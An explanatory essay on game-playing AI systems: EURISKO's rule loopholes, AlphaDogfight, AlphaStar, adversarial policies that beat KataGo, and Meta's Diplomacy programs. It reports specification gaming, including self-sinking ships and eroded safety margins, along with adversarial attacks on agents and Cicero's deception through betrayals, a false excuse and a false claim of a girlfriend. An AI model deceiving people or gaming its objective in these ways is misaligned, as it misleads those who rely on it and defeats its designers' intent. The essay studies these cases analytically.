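The winning fleet had lost 50 ships by the fourth exchange. With a crew of about a hundred or more on each, that comes to at least 5,000 imaginary people. Nobody in the tournament had reason to care about these losses, because the organisers restored the winning fleet to full strength after every battle.

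A real navy can't count on that. In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank an average of 0.75 ships, while each of Lenat's sank about 0.05. If Lenat's 46 surviving ships then fought a fresh fleet of 20 at those rates, about 6 of them would be left after three exchanges, facing 15 enemy ships.

The tactic was therefore good partly because losing ships carried no penalty. A human player took second place with a similar, less extreme fleet, so the idea wasn't peculiar to the program. Still, most players had missed it. *Note to Self* reports that conventional fleets won the two other *Traveller* fleet tournaments held that year.

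### Ships that sank themselves

Some of EURISKO's other discoveries were closer to cheating. When a hit killed crew, the rules cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit still left enough crew. This trick sacrificed nobody, and the game's designers would presumably want to correct the rule once they knew. In a paper game, the rules act as the simulator, so a player can exploit a gap in them like a bug in a simulator.

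The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that ordinary enemy ships could not hit it. The idea came from a simulated battle in which the winning side could not destroy such a ship, the last survivor of an otherwise awful fleet. In case an opponent had the same idea, EURISKO then searched for a ship that could hit it. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and a single weapon that was weak against armour but easy to aim.

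In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if the battle went badly, he would leave only the agile ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and then start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

The tournament directors were "chagrined", Lenat writes, and for 1982 they banned repairs, which made the agile ship almost useless. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes two more changes. The directors banned a type of fighter designed by EURISKO that carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier and then discarded it. Players had to hold back part of the fleet as fuel tankers, and Lenat had used warships for this so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones in the rear. The directors slowed these exchanges.

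Lenat thought the revised rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole led to a tactic in which a damaged ship fired on itself and sank. If it had stayed afloat, it would have reduced the whole fleet's agility and made the other ships easier to hit.

Suppose a fleet has a 70% chance of winning with the damaged ship and a 75% chance without it. Sinking the ship raises the expected reward, $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of winning, from 0.40 to 0.50. Under an objective that counts only victory, the ship has negative value and the crew's lives don't count. An admiral who valued the ship and crew at more than 0.10 on the same scale would keep them. Real navies have also sunk their own crippled ships, but they try to take the crew off first. Lenat presents the tactic as a loophole and doesn't describe a tournament battle in which it happened, so it is unclear whether it was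 ever used against an opponent.

The 1981 ships were slow but heavily armoured. In 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to come back, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Krakovna began, gives "stationary and defenseless" ships as an example of how EURISKO won, but that description fits neither fleet.

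It is hard to tell how much of this the program found by itself. Lenat read its results about every 12 hours of running time, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. He wrote that the program came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the value of most of them.

Those estimates come from Lenat, who built EURISKO. *Found*, a post on a forum about old computers, reports that the source code of one of his earlier programs has turned up in public archives, possibly along with EURISKO and its *Traveller* material. If EURISKO is there, someone could run it without Lenat and see how well it does.

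Lenat called the discoveries loopholes in the rules and did not claim to have learned anything about naval warfare. He saw nothing wrong with finding loopholes, because he had set out to win a tournament.

### Five fights to nil

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn the basic manoeuvres of a fighter pilot. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build an arena for simulated fights (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by a competing team from Lockheed Martin, describes fights between two aircraft within visual range of each other, in a simulator with a detailed model of how an F-16 flies.

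Eight teams competed over three rounds in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that in the first round their agents fought five programs written by Johns Hopkins APL. Heron Systems, a defence contractor from Maryland, finished first, and the rest of the top four were Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences and PhysicsAI (DARPA, 2020). On 20 August 2020, Heron's agent won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", according to APL.

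If the two had been equally good, the agent would have had about a 3% chance ($0.5^5$) of winning all five fights, so it was very probably better than Banger in this simulator. But Banger was only one pilot, and he had to fight without feeling the motion of the aircraft.

Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired its gun just before the two aircraft passed. US Air Force training rules forbid such head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide, and winning a practice fight isn't worth that risk. The attack may still be a good tactic in combat, but pilots who train under these rules get little practice in making such attacks or avoiding them.

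The entries ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned the whole task, so the teams did not all use the same training reward. Lockheed Martin's agent had several policies, each for a different part of a fight, and learned to switch between them. The contest itself rewarded shooting down the opponent with the gun.

A head-on attack was easier in the simulator than it would be in the air. Two jets each flying at 200 metres per second approach each other at 400, so from 800 metres apart they meet in two seconds. In that time, a pilot has to judge the other aircraft's path, aim, fire and turn away, and a half-second delay uses up 200 of the 800 metres. The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position and speed, which an agent in a real aircraft would have to estimate from sensors that are sometimes wrong.

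A collision was also cheap. At worst it could cost an agent the fight, and the next one began with two undamaged aircraft.

### What happens to the safety margin

A *safety margin* is the distance that people keep from a disaster in case they have misjudged something. An agent trained to maximise expected reward will tend to keep only as much of it as the reward pays for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent can choose the distance $d$, in metres, at which it passes the enemy. Its chance of a hit is $0.6 - 0.002d$, and its chance of a collision is $e^{-d/10}$. If a hit is worth 1 and a collision costs $C$, the expected reward is

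$$V(d) = 0.6 - 0.002\,d - C\,e^{-d/10}$$

If $C$ is above 0.02, this is highest at $d = 10 \ln(50\,C)$. At any lower price, the best distance is zero.

| Price of a collision | Best passing distance | Chance of a hit | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 39 m | 52% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 108 m | 38% | 0.002% |

If the penalty for a crash is 1, a 2% risk of collision is worth taking, and it hardly affects the average score over thousands of simulated fights. A pilot who made a hundred passes at that risk would have only a 13% chance of surviving them all.

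An agent that maximises expected reward can still keep a safety margin. With a penalty of 1,000, the same calculation produces a cautious agent. But designers have to set that penalty themselves, and they may overlook it when the simulator starts a new fight after every crash.

The best distance also depends on the agent having exact information. If sensor errors made the chance of a collision fall only half as fast with distance, as $e^{-d/20}$, the agent that passes at 39 metres would collide 14% of the time instead of 2%. At 108 metres, the chance would still be below 0.5%. Human pilots keep a margin partly because they know their estimates can be wrong. An agent trained in a simulator without such errors does not learn to keep this part of the margin, even if the designers have set the right penalty for a collision.

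### Shocking moves that experts adopted

People sometimes avoid a move only out of habit. Go players learn to play a shoulder hit, a move placed diagonally beside an opponent's stone, on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. In the interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that people now consider such a move reasonable.

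Poker has a similar case, where the risk is easier to calculate. Libratus, a program that beat champion players in 2017, made *overbets*, which are bets larger than the amount already in the pot. Overbets look reckless because they risk so many chips on one hand, and Dharna and colleagues note that they were not part of top-level play at the time.

A larger bet makes the opponent's decision harder. If the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100, the opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200, and needs at least a one in three chance of winning to make the call worthwhile. If the player bets 200, the opponent must pay 200 for a chance to win 300, and needs at least a 40% chance. The player can therefore bluff more often with the larger bet. A later program, Pluribus, extended the strategy to six-player games and also beat professionals.

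These cases are a good reason not to reject a tactic just because experts dislike it. However, the Go and poker programs trained on the same game that the experts play. Losing a stone or a stack of chips means the same in training as in a professional game, so professionals can test a new move by playing it.

When the *Traveller* organisers changed the rules, they partly tested EURISKO's tactics. The agile ship lost its value without repairs, and most of the fleet that won in 1982 lacked the heavy armour of 1981. But the new fleet still relied on small weapons. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first, for having almost no large guns, although the new rules had made large guns much cheaper.

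More fights in the same simulator would not show whether the head-on gun attack is a product of that simulator, however many pilots lost. DARPA's programme later moved to real aircraft, where safety limits applied. A cheaper test would be to add sensor errors to the simulator, increase the penalty for collisions, retrain the agents and see whether they still fly straight at the enemy.

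## Beating an opponent without playing well

Heron's agent won all five of its fights against one F-16 pilot, but that doesn't show how it would do against a pilot who fights differently. A win record doesn't separate how well an agent plays the game from how well it does against the opponents it has met. The two can be very different. One of the strongest Go programs in the world, for example, loses almost every game to a player that amateurs can beat.

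### Training in a circle

Suppose a game has three ways of playing, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of games. An agent in self-play starts with A, and each round of training looks for whatever beats the latest version. The agent switches to C, then to B, then back to A. Each version beats the one before it in 80% of games, so a chart of those results would look like steady progress, even though the agent is no stronger after 300 rounds than it was at the start.

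In such a game, any agent that always makes the same choice has an opponent that beats it 80% of the time. The safe strategy is to pick A, B or C at random with equal probability. An opponent who plays C then wins 80% of the games against A, 20% against B and 50% against C, which averages 50%. Opponents who play A or B also average 50%. This mixture is a *Nash equilibrium*, which in a two-player zero-sum game with equal sides means that no opponent can do better than break even against it. An agent's *exploitability* is how far above 50% an opponent's win rate against it can get. It is 30 percentage points for an agent that always plays A, and zero for the mixture.

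*Fictitious self-play* trains the agent against all its earlier versions instead of only the latest. Once strategies A, B and C are equally common among those versions, no strategy wins more than half its games against them, so training no longer makes the agent cycle through the three.

### AlphaStar's league

Three Protoss units in *StarCraft II* counter one another in a circle. Immortals are strong against Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot down flying Void Rays, and Void Rays can attack Immortals, which can't shoot upwards. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about the company's program for the game, uses these units to explain why plain self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies.

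The program's early agents favoured rushes, attacks made before the opponent is ready. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the first version, mentions quick attacks with Photon Cannons (gun towers) and Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). A rush can win at once against an unprepared opponent, but it usually leaves the attacker behind if it fails. As training went on, the agents discarded rushes for other strategies, such as building a stronger economy.

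*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version of AlphaStar. Its networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them with 1 for a win, however late, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents were also penalized for straying from human play and sometimes received extra reward for following a human's opening, so the training did not count only victory.

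DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game. It replaced the single agent with a *league* of twelve, which had different jobs:

- Three *main agents*, one for each army, tried to beat everyone.
- Three *main exploiters* trained against the main agents to find their current weaknesses. An exploiter that succeeded left a frozen copy in the league and started again from the imitation of human play.
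- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses that all the players in the league shared.

The exploiters didn't have to be good players. An exploiter with one trick that beat the main agent was useful even if every other agent could counter the trick, because the main agent then had to learn to counter it.

The league also had to make sure that the main agents met these tricks often enough. In half of its games, a main agent faced past players chosen with a probability proportional to

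$$(1 - x)^k$$

where $x$ is the main agent's chance of beating that player and $k$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 94%, which looks excellent. If the league chose opponents evenly, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of these games and could almost ignore it. With $k = 2$, it meets the exploiter in about 77% of them.

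The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. As training went on, the main exploiters had less success, and the main agents did better against test opponents the league had never played. Both results suggest the main agents became harder to exploit. On the public game server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three armies.

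But AlphaStar played those games anonymously, so its opponents didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games don't measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. MaNa, a leading professional, said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses" in the final version.

### MaNa's win and the dispute over speed

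The professional player MaNa had found a weakness in the first version of AlphaStar. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat TLO, another professional, 5–0 and then beat MaNa by the same score. DeepMind used a different agent from the league in each game, so a weakness that a player noticed in one game might not be there in the next.

In January 2019, MaNa won a live match against a new agent. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a *StarCraft* fan site, the agent relied on massed Stalkers, while MaNa scouted carefully and built an overpowering army of Immortals. The agent stuck with a unit that had a well-known counter. This is only one game, though, and the agent had other handicaps. It had trained for just seven days and had to move a camera around the map as a human does, while the December agents could see everything visible to their units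 at once.

Stalkers can be much more effective than usual when a player controls each one quickly and precisely, which is partly why AlphaStar's speed became controversial. DeepMind reported that the December agents averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But an agent with that average could still act much faster in bursts. In a ten-minute game, it could fight for a total of one minute at 1,000 actions per minute and spend the other nine at 200.

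Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in a widely read analysis that AlphaStar won because of such bursts. According to the LessWrong post *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, he found rates above 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time, and above 1,500 for fractions of a second. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*, estimated that DeepMind's limits would allow 50 actions in one second. DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar won through better decisions, but five days after its announcement it added a note that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. DeepMind also explained there that TLO's high average came partly from rapid-fire keys.

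Boing Boing reports that Pietikäinen suspected AlphaStar had copied the human habit of clicking needlessly, and that DeepMind had to allow high speeds because it couldn't train the habit away. The second suspicion is less likely given the later version, which reached Grandmaster under a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds that TLO had approved. In a smaller experiment, raising the limit made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining their control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

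No limit on a program's speed will satisfy everyone. One commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that even at human speed, a program never misses with the mouse. The 10–0 record doesn't show how good AlphaStar's strategy was, because the same record could come from sound strategy at human speed or from mediocre strategy with inhuman control.

### Winning by falling over

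AlphaStar's exploiters were training partners, whereas an *adversarial policy* is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent by provoking its mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such agents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a blocker had to stop a runner from reaching a finish line.

The researchers took runners and other players that an earlier project had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They stopped training these players, the victims, and trained an adversary against each one for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It had no access to the victim's weights and could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

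The adversary that replaced the blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then usually fell over without being touched. The adversary never learned to block or even to stand up, yet it won 86% of its games, while the normal blocker won 47%.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the observed position of the opponent's body at a typical starting position.

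| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the runner can see it | Opponent's wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

When the runner couldn't see what its opponent was doing, it did worse against the normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary. The runner could therefore run past a body on the ground, and it had lost because of how the adversary's posture affected its network.

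The researchers tested the runner against an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all, to check whether any strange behaviour might confuse a network that had only met normal opponents. Each opponent won less than 1% of its games, so the posture had to be one that training had found to work against this runner.

Falling over doesn't work in simulated sumo, where the first to fall loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games, fewer than normal opponents did.

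Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training it against both opponents mostly avoided this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying in the way and tripping the runner, which is closer to real blocking.

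### The ring that KataGo does not see

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked may have been easy to confuse because they were worse than people at running and wrestling. Some researchers also expected circles to matter less among strong players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested both ideas on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

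KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Researchers trained an adversary from random weights against a frozen KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and KataGo passed too early, while some of the adversary's stones still stood in its territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones, but under the computer rules the stones stay and the territory doesn't count. KataGo had trained under those rules, and without search it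 lost 99.9% of these games.

The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained a new adversary, which played very differently. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

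| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

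The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats every amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is the same circle as A, B and C, with one player, KataGo, far above human level.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by strangers on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other strong Go programs, so the adversary had not merely memorised a sequence of moves that happened to beat one network.

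### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions containing rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defence and two others would hold against adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

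In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the third, they trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional network*, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. The new program used a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

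| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. The other attacks were variations on the ring. A person would see a long ring and a round one as the same trap, and Tseng and colleagues report that the two are about equally easy to avoid. But the variations were different enough for the trained networks that learning to handle one gave little protection against the next.

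The defences did help, since the separately trained attack on the nine-round program won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power. Across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. A program might therefore become safe after training against enough different attacks, if someone could find them with less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one faster method, MADRID, which searches for situations that make an agent blunder instead of training an adversary. Since 2024, nobody appears to have published a defence of KataGo that withstands new attacks.

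Since the type of network is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so neither side tries to build the trap or learns to defend against it. A league like AlphaStar's might have found the trap, because an exploiter that stumbled on it would have kept winning. Tseng and colleagues list such methods as promising but did not test them.

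### Did the adversaries do anything wrong?

The researchers rewarded each adversary for defeating one particular opponent. The adversaries did so and exposed the weaknesses the researchers were looking for. Calling the collapsing blocker or the ring-builder a bad player means judging it by a goal it wasn't given. In the circle of A, B and C, an agent whose only opponent always plays A should play C, which wins 80% of its games, rather than the safe mixture, which wins only 50%.

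This reply applies to the adversaries but not to KataGo, which was trained to win against copies of itself, while its designers wanted a program that plays well against anyone. This difference hardly mattered to most users. Go players had practised with KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. It became important only when someone searched for it, which an enemy in a war would have every reason to do.

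The reply is also less comforting for anyone who trains an agent for use outside the game. A military planner who trains a policy against a simulated enemy wants it to beat the real one. If the simulated enemy always plays A, training will produce C, which wins 80% of its games against A but only 20% if the real enemy plays B. The training record would look the same for a policy that would win 80% of its games against both.

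Testing against other opponents can reveal the difference, and some of them should be weak. A few games against amateurs were enough to expose the KataGo adversary, which would have looked like the best Go player in the world if KataGo had been its only test. To find out whether an agent has a weakness that others can exploit, researchers can freeze it and train an attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule one out, since KataGo's defences also looked sound until someone trained a new adversary.

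## Alliances and betrayal among several players

KataGo faced one opponent at a time, so whatever hurt the opponent helped KataGo. With three or more players, hurting one opponent doesn't always help. Suppose three armies of 10 units each want to be the last one standing. If two fight and lose 4 units each, the third leads with 10 units to their 6 each without fighting. Two armies that attack the third together have 20 units against 10, so each army wants a partner. But only one army can be the last, so each partner has to guess when the other will turn on it.

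A player who keeps promises builds trust and can persuade a neighbour to leave a border unguarded. Attacking across that border may gain a lot, but it uses up the trust, so it will probably work only once.

### Seven players and 34 centres

Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules. The map has 34 supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player wins by reaching 18 centres. All the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the full game, players talk between moves, but their agreements are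 not binding.

Experienced players often combine to stop a leader, so many games end in a draw. A common scoring system then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, the share

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose five players remain, with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. The leader's share is 100/250, or 40%, and the second player's is 26%. If these two are allies and the leader takes two of the second player's centres in a surprise attack, the leader's share rises to 54% and the ally's falls to 14%.

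The shares always add up to 100%, so the seven players can't all gain together. But any two can gain at the expense of the other five, which is impossible in a two-player game. Perhaps for this reason, Bakhtin and colleagues call the game zero-sum in one appendix and general-sum in another.

Whether a betrayal is worthwhile depends on how much longer the game is likely to last. Suppose an alliance gains a player one extra centre a year, and the game has a 20% chance of ending before each further year. The alliance would then last another $0.8/0.2 = 4$ years on average, so a betrayal that ends it for good has to gain more than 4 centres. If the chance of ending is 40%, the threshold is only 1.5 centres.

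### Diplodocus, which could not talk

Self-play works less well in Diplomacy than in Go. A Nash equilibrium strategy protects an agent in a two-player zero-sum game like Go, but in Diplomacy the other six players can gang up on it, and it needs partners who interpret its moves as it expects. Bakhtin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two agents trained separately, and equally well, could each look very weak when playing among copies of the other, because they had learned incompatible ways of cooperating.

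DORA, a program that learned entirely from self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. Against six humans, its average score was 13%, slightly below the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give. One expert who reviewed its games noted that it tended to attack too many players at once, without accounting for the likelihood that they would turn against it.

Diplodocus, by Meta, also learned from self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play. It plays the version of the game without conversation, so players can communicate only through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each, with average scores of 27% and 26%, about twice an equal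 share among seven players. They ranked first and third among players with at least five games, although the margins of error were too wide to show that either was better than the best human.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's next Diplomacy program, described some of Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early on and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking its weak western border. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them.

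In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland. Players can build new units only in their home centres, so England could no longer replace its losses. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

In the third story, Zijlstra himself played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which were no immediate danger to him, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These orders had no tactical use, and Zijlstra interpreted them as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

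### Bold or deceptive

The retreat from England was bold because it put Diplodocus's own position at risk, but everyone could see where its units were, and the plan didn't rely on anyone believing something false. The attack on Austria, however, worked because Diplodocus's own orders had led Zijlstra to expect friendship.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the plan would have worked if the other players had known about it. Zijlstra would have kept his defences in place, and the attack on Austria would have failed. England's retreat would probably have worked about as well. Germany's naval strategy is harder to classify. A French player who knew how much depended on the western border might well have attacked it, but Diplodocus had done nothing to mislead France. The fleets really were going to Scandinavia, and the French players drew the wrong conclusion themselves.

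Zijlstra lost his centres in the attack on Austria, but it is less clear whether Diplodocus was already preparing that attack when it sent the friendly signals. On each turn the program considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and looks one turn ahead, using a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position is. The support orders may have been the best choice on one turn and the attack the best choice on the next, with no plan connecting them. One expert in the tournament study noticed that Diplodocus seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. But the network had learned from many games how positions tend to develop, so it may have rated a position more highly because a trusting neighbour was about to become vulnerable.

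Zijlstra gives no figures for how often any of this happened. Some of what he describes fits the comments of the three experts, who each reviewed different games without knowing which program had played them. Two called one version of Diplodocus "exceptional" and "very strong". The third called it very weak and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures".

Zijlstra adopted part of the style. When he is under attack, he now heads for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of protecting his home centres. That helped him keep up with the program for much of one tournament. He still won't play the full naval opening. He suspects it would raise his average score, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

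### Cicero and the filter on its messages

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game, including conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced it in 2022. One part of the program planned its moves, and a language model wrote several possible messages based on them. Filters then rejected unsuitable messages. According to Zijlstra, one filter checked whether sending a message would help Cicero's position.

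In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

Zijlstra says that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, and that this was good strategy because every lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. But this honesty, combined with the filter, sometimes kept Cicero silent. If it had decided to attack an ally, every honest message about its plans would have warned the victim, so the filter rejected them all. Cicero also sometimes fell silent when an ally turned down its plan and proposed a worse one.

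On the next turn, Cicero often apologised to a player it was still working with, saying that it hadn't seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from human players, who often give the same excuse after failing to reply. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. Many players treated the move as an honest mistake and continued to cooperate, even though Cicero kept what it had gained.

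The excuse was untrue. A rule that ties messages to planned moves would not catch it, because such a rule compares statements like "I will move to Belgium" with the orders the program is about to submit, and those orders don't show when a message arrived.

### The charge of premeditated deception

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues accused Cicero of premeditated deception, breaking agreements and telling outright lies. In one of their examples, repeated in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Cicero promised to support England while secretly arranging with Germany to attack England. In another, Cicero gave a human player the impression that it was a person with a girlfriend. Park and colleagues argue that repeated deception helped Cicero win one game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

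Meta's researchers had said they wanted dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and they had excluded deceptive messages from the training data. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that every message matched Cicero's plan at the time, but that the plan sometimes changed afterwards. Adam Lerer, another developer, said that Cicero was not good at estimating how much a particular lie would hurt it later, which was one reason they had given up on deception.

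Lewis's explanation could account for many broken promises. Cicero might promise to support England, receive a better offer from Germany a minute later, and change its plan without telling England. Under this explanation, no message was a lie when Cicero sent it. But "premeditated" means that Cicero never intended to keep the promise, and quotations from the chat can't settle that. Settling it would require comparing each promise with the moves Cicero was planning at the time, which the program can record.

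The girlfriend is a different matter, because no change of plan could make that claim true.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies a system by what it leads others to believe, which avoids the question of intention. By that standard Cicero was deceptive, even though its developers tried to make it honest. The standard makes sense for someone who has to deal with the system, because England is equally exposed whether Cicero planned the betrayal or changed plans later. It is less useful to an engineer, because a program that lies needs a different fix from one that fails to mention a new plan.

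### Tactics did most of the work

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's success depended on its messages to other players. They ran 24 games in which two to four humans played alongside copies of Cicero. This time the humans knew that programs were taking part, and they marked each message they sent as true or a lie and each message they received as believable or not.

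Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. Its lead over humans was largest as Austria, where it finished with 7.9 centres on average and humans with 1.0. As Italy, which has to coordinate fleets and armies closely, Cicero averaged 4.1 centres and humans 3.9.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before the talking began. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player who received it then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%.

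They also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Some of these could say anything, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Even the most helpful kind of conversation added only about 0.2 centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

So Cicero probably won mainly through its moves, which weakens the claim that it won by deception. But no humans played in the 180 games, and a human may respond to a friendly message that another copy of Cicero would ignore. Nobody tested a silent Cicero against humans who could talk to one another.

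The figures on honesty are harder to interpret. A program searched the messages for promised moves that the sender then didn't make. It found them in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of humans' messages to one another. But only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. Because it looked only for broken promises about moves, it also couldn't detect silence or a false excuse, the two methods Zijlstra describes.

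The humans, however, suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other humans. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five of the 45 deliberate lies that players told one another. Humans also reported lying more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

### Contracts that agents could break

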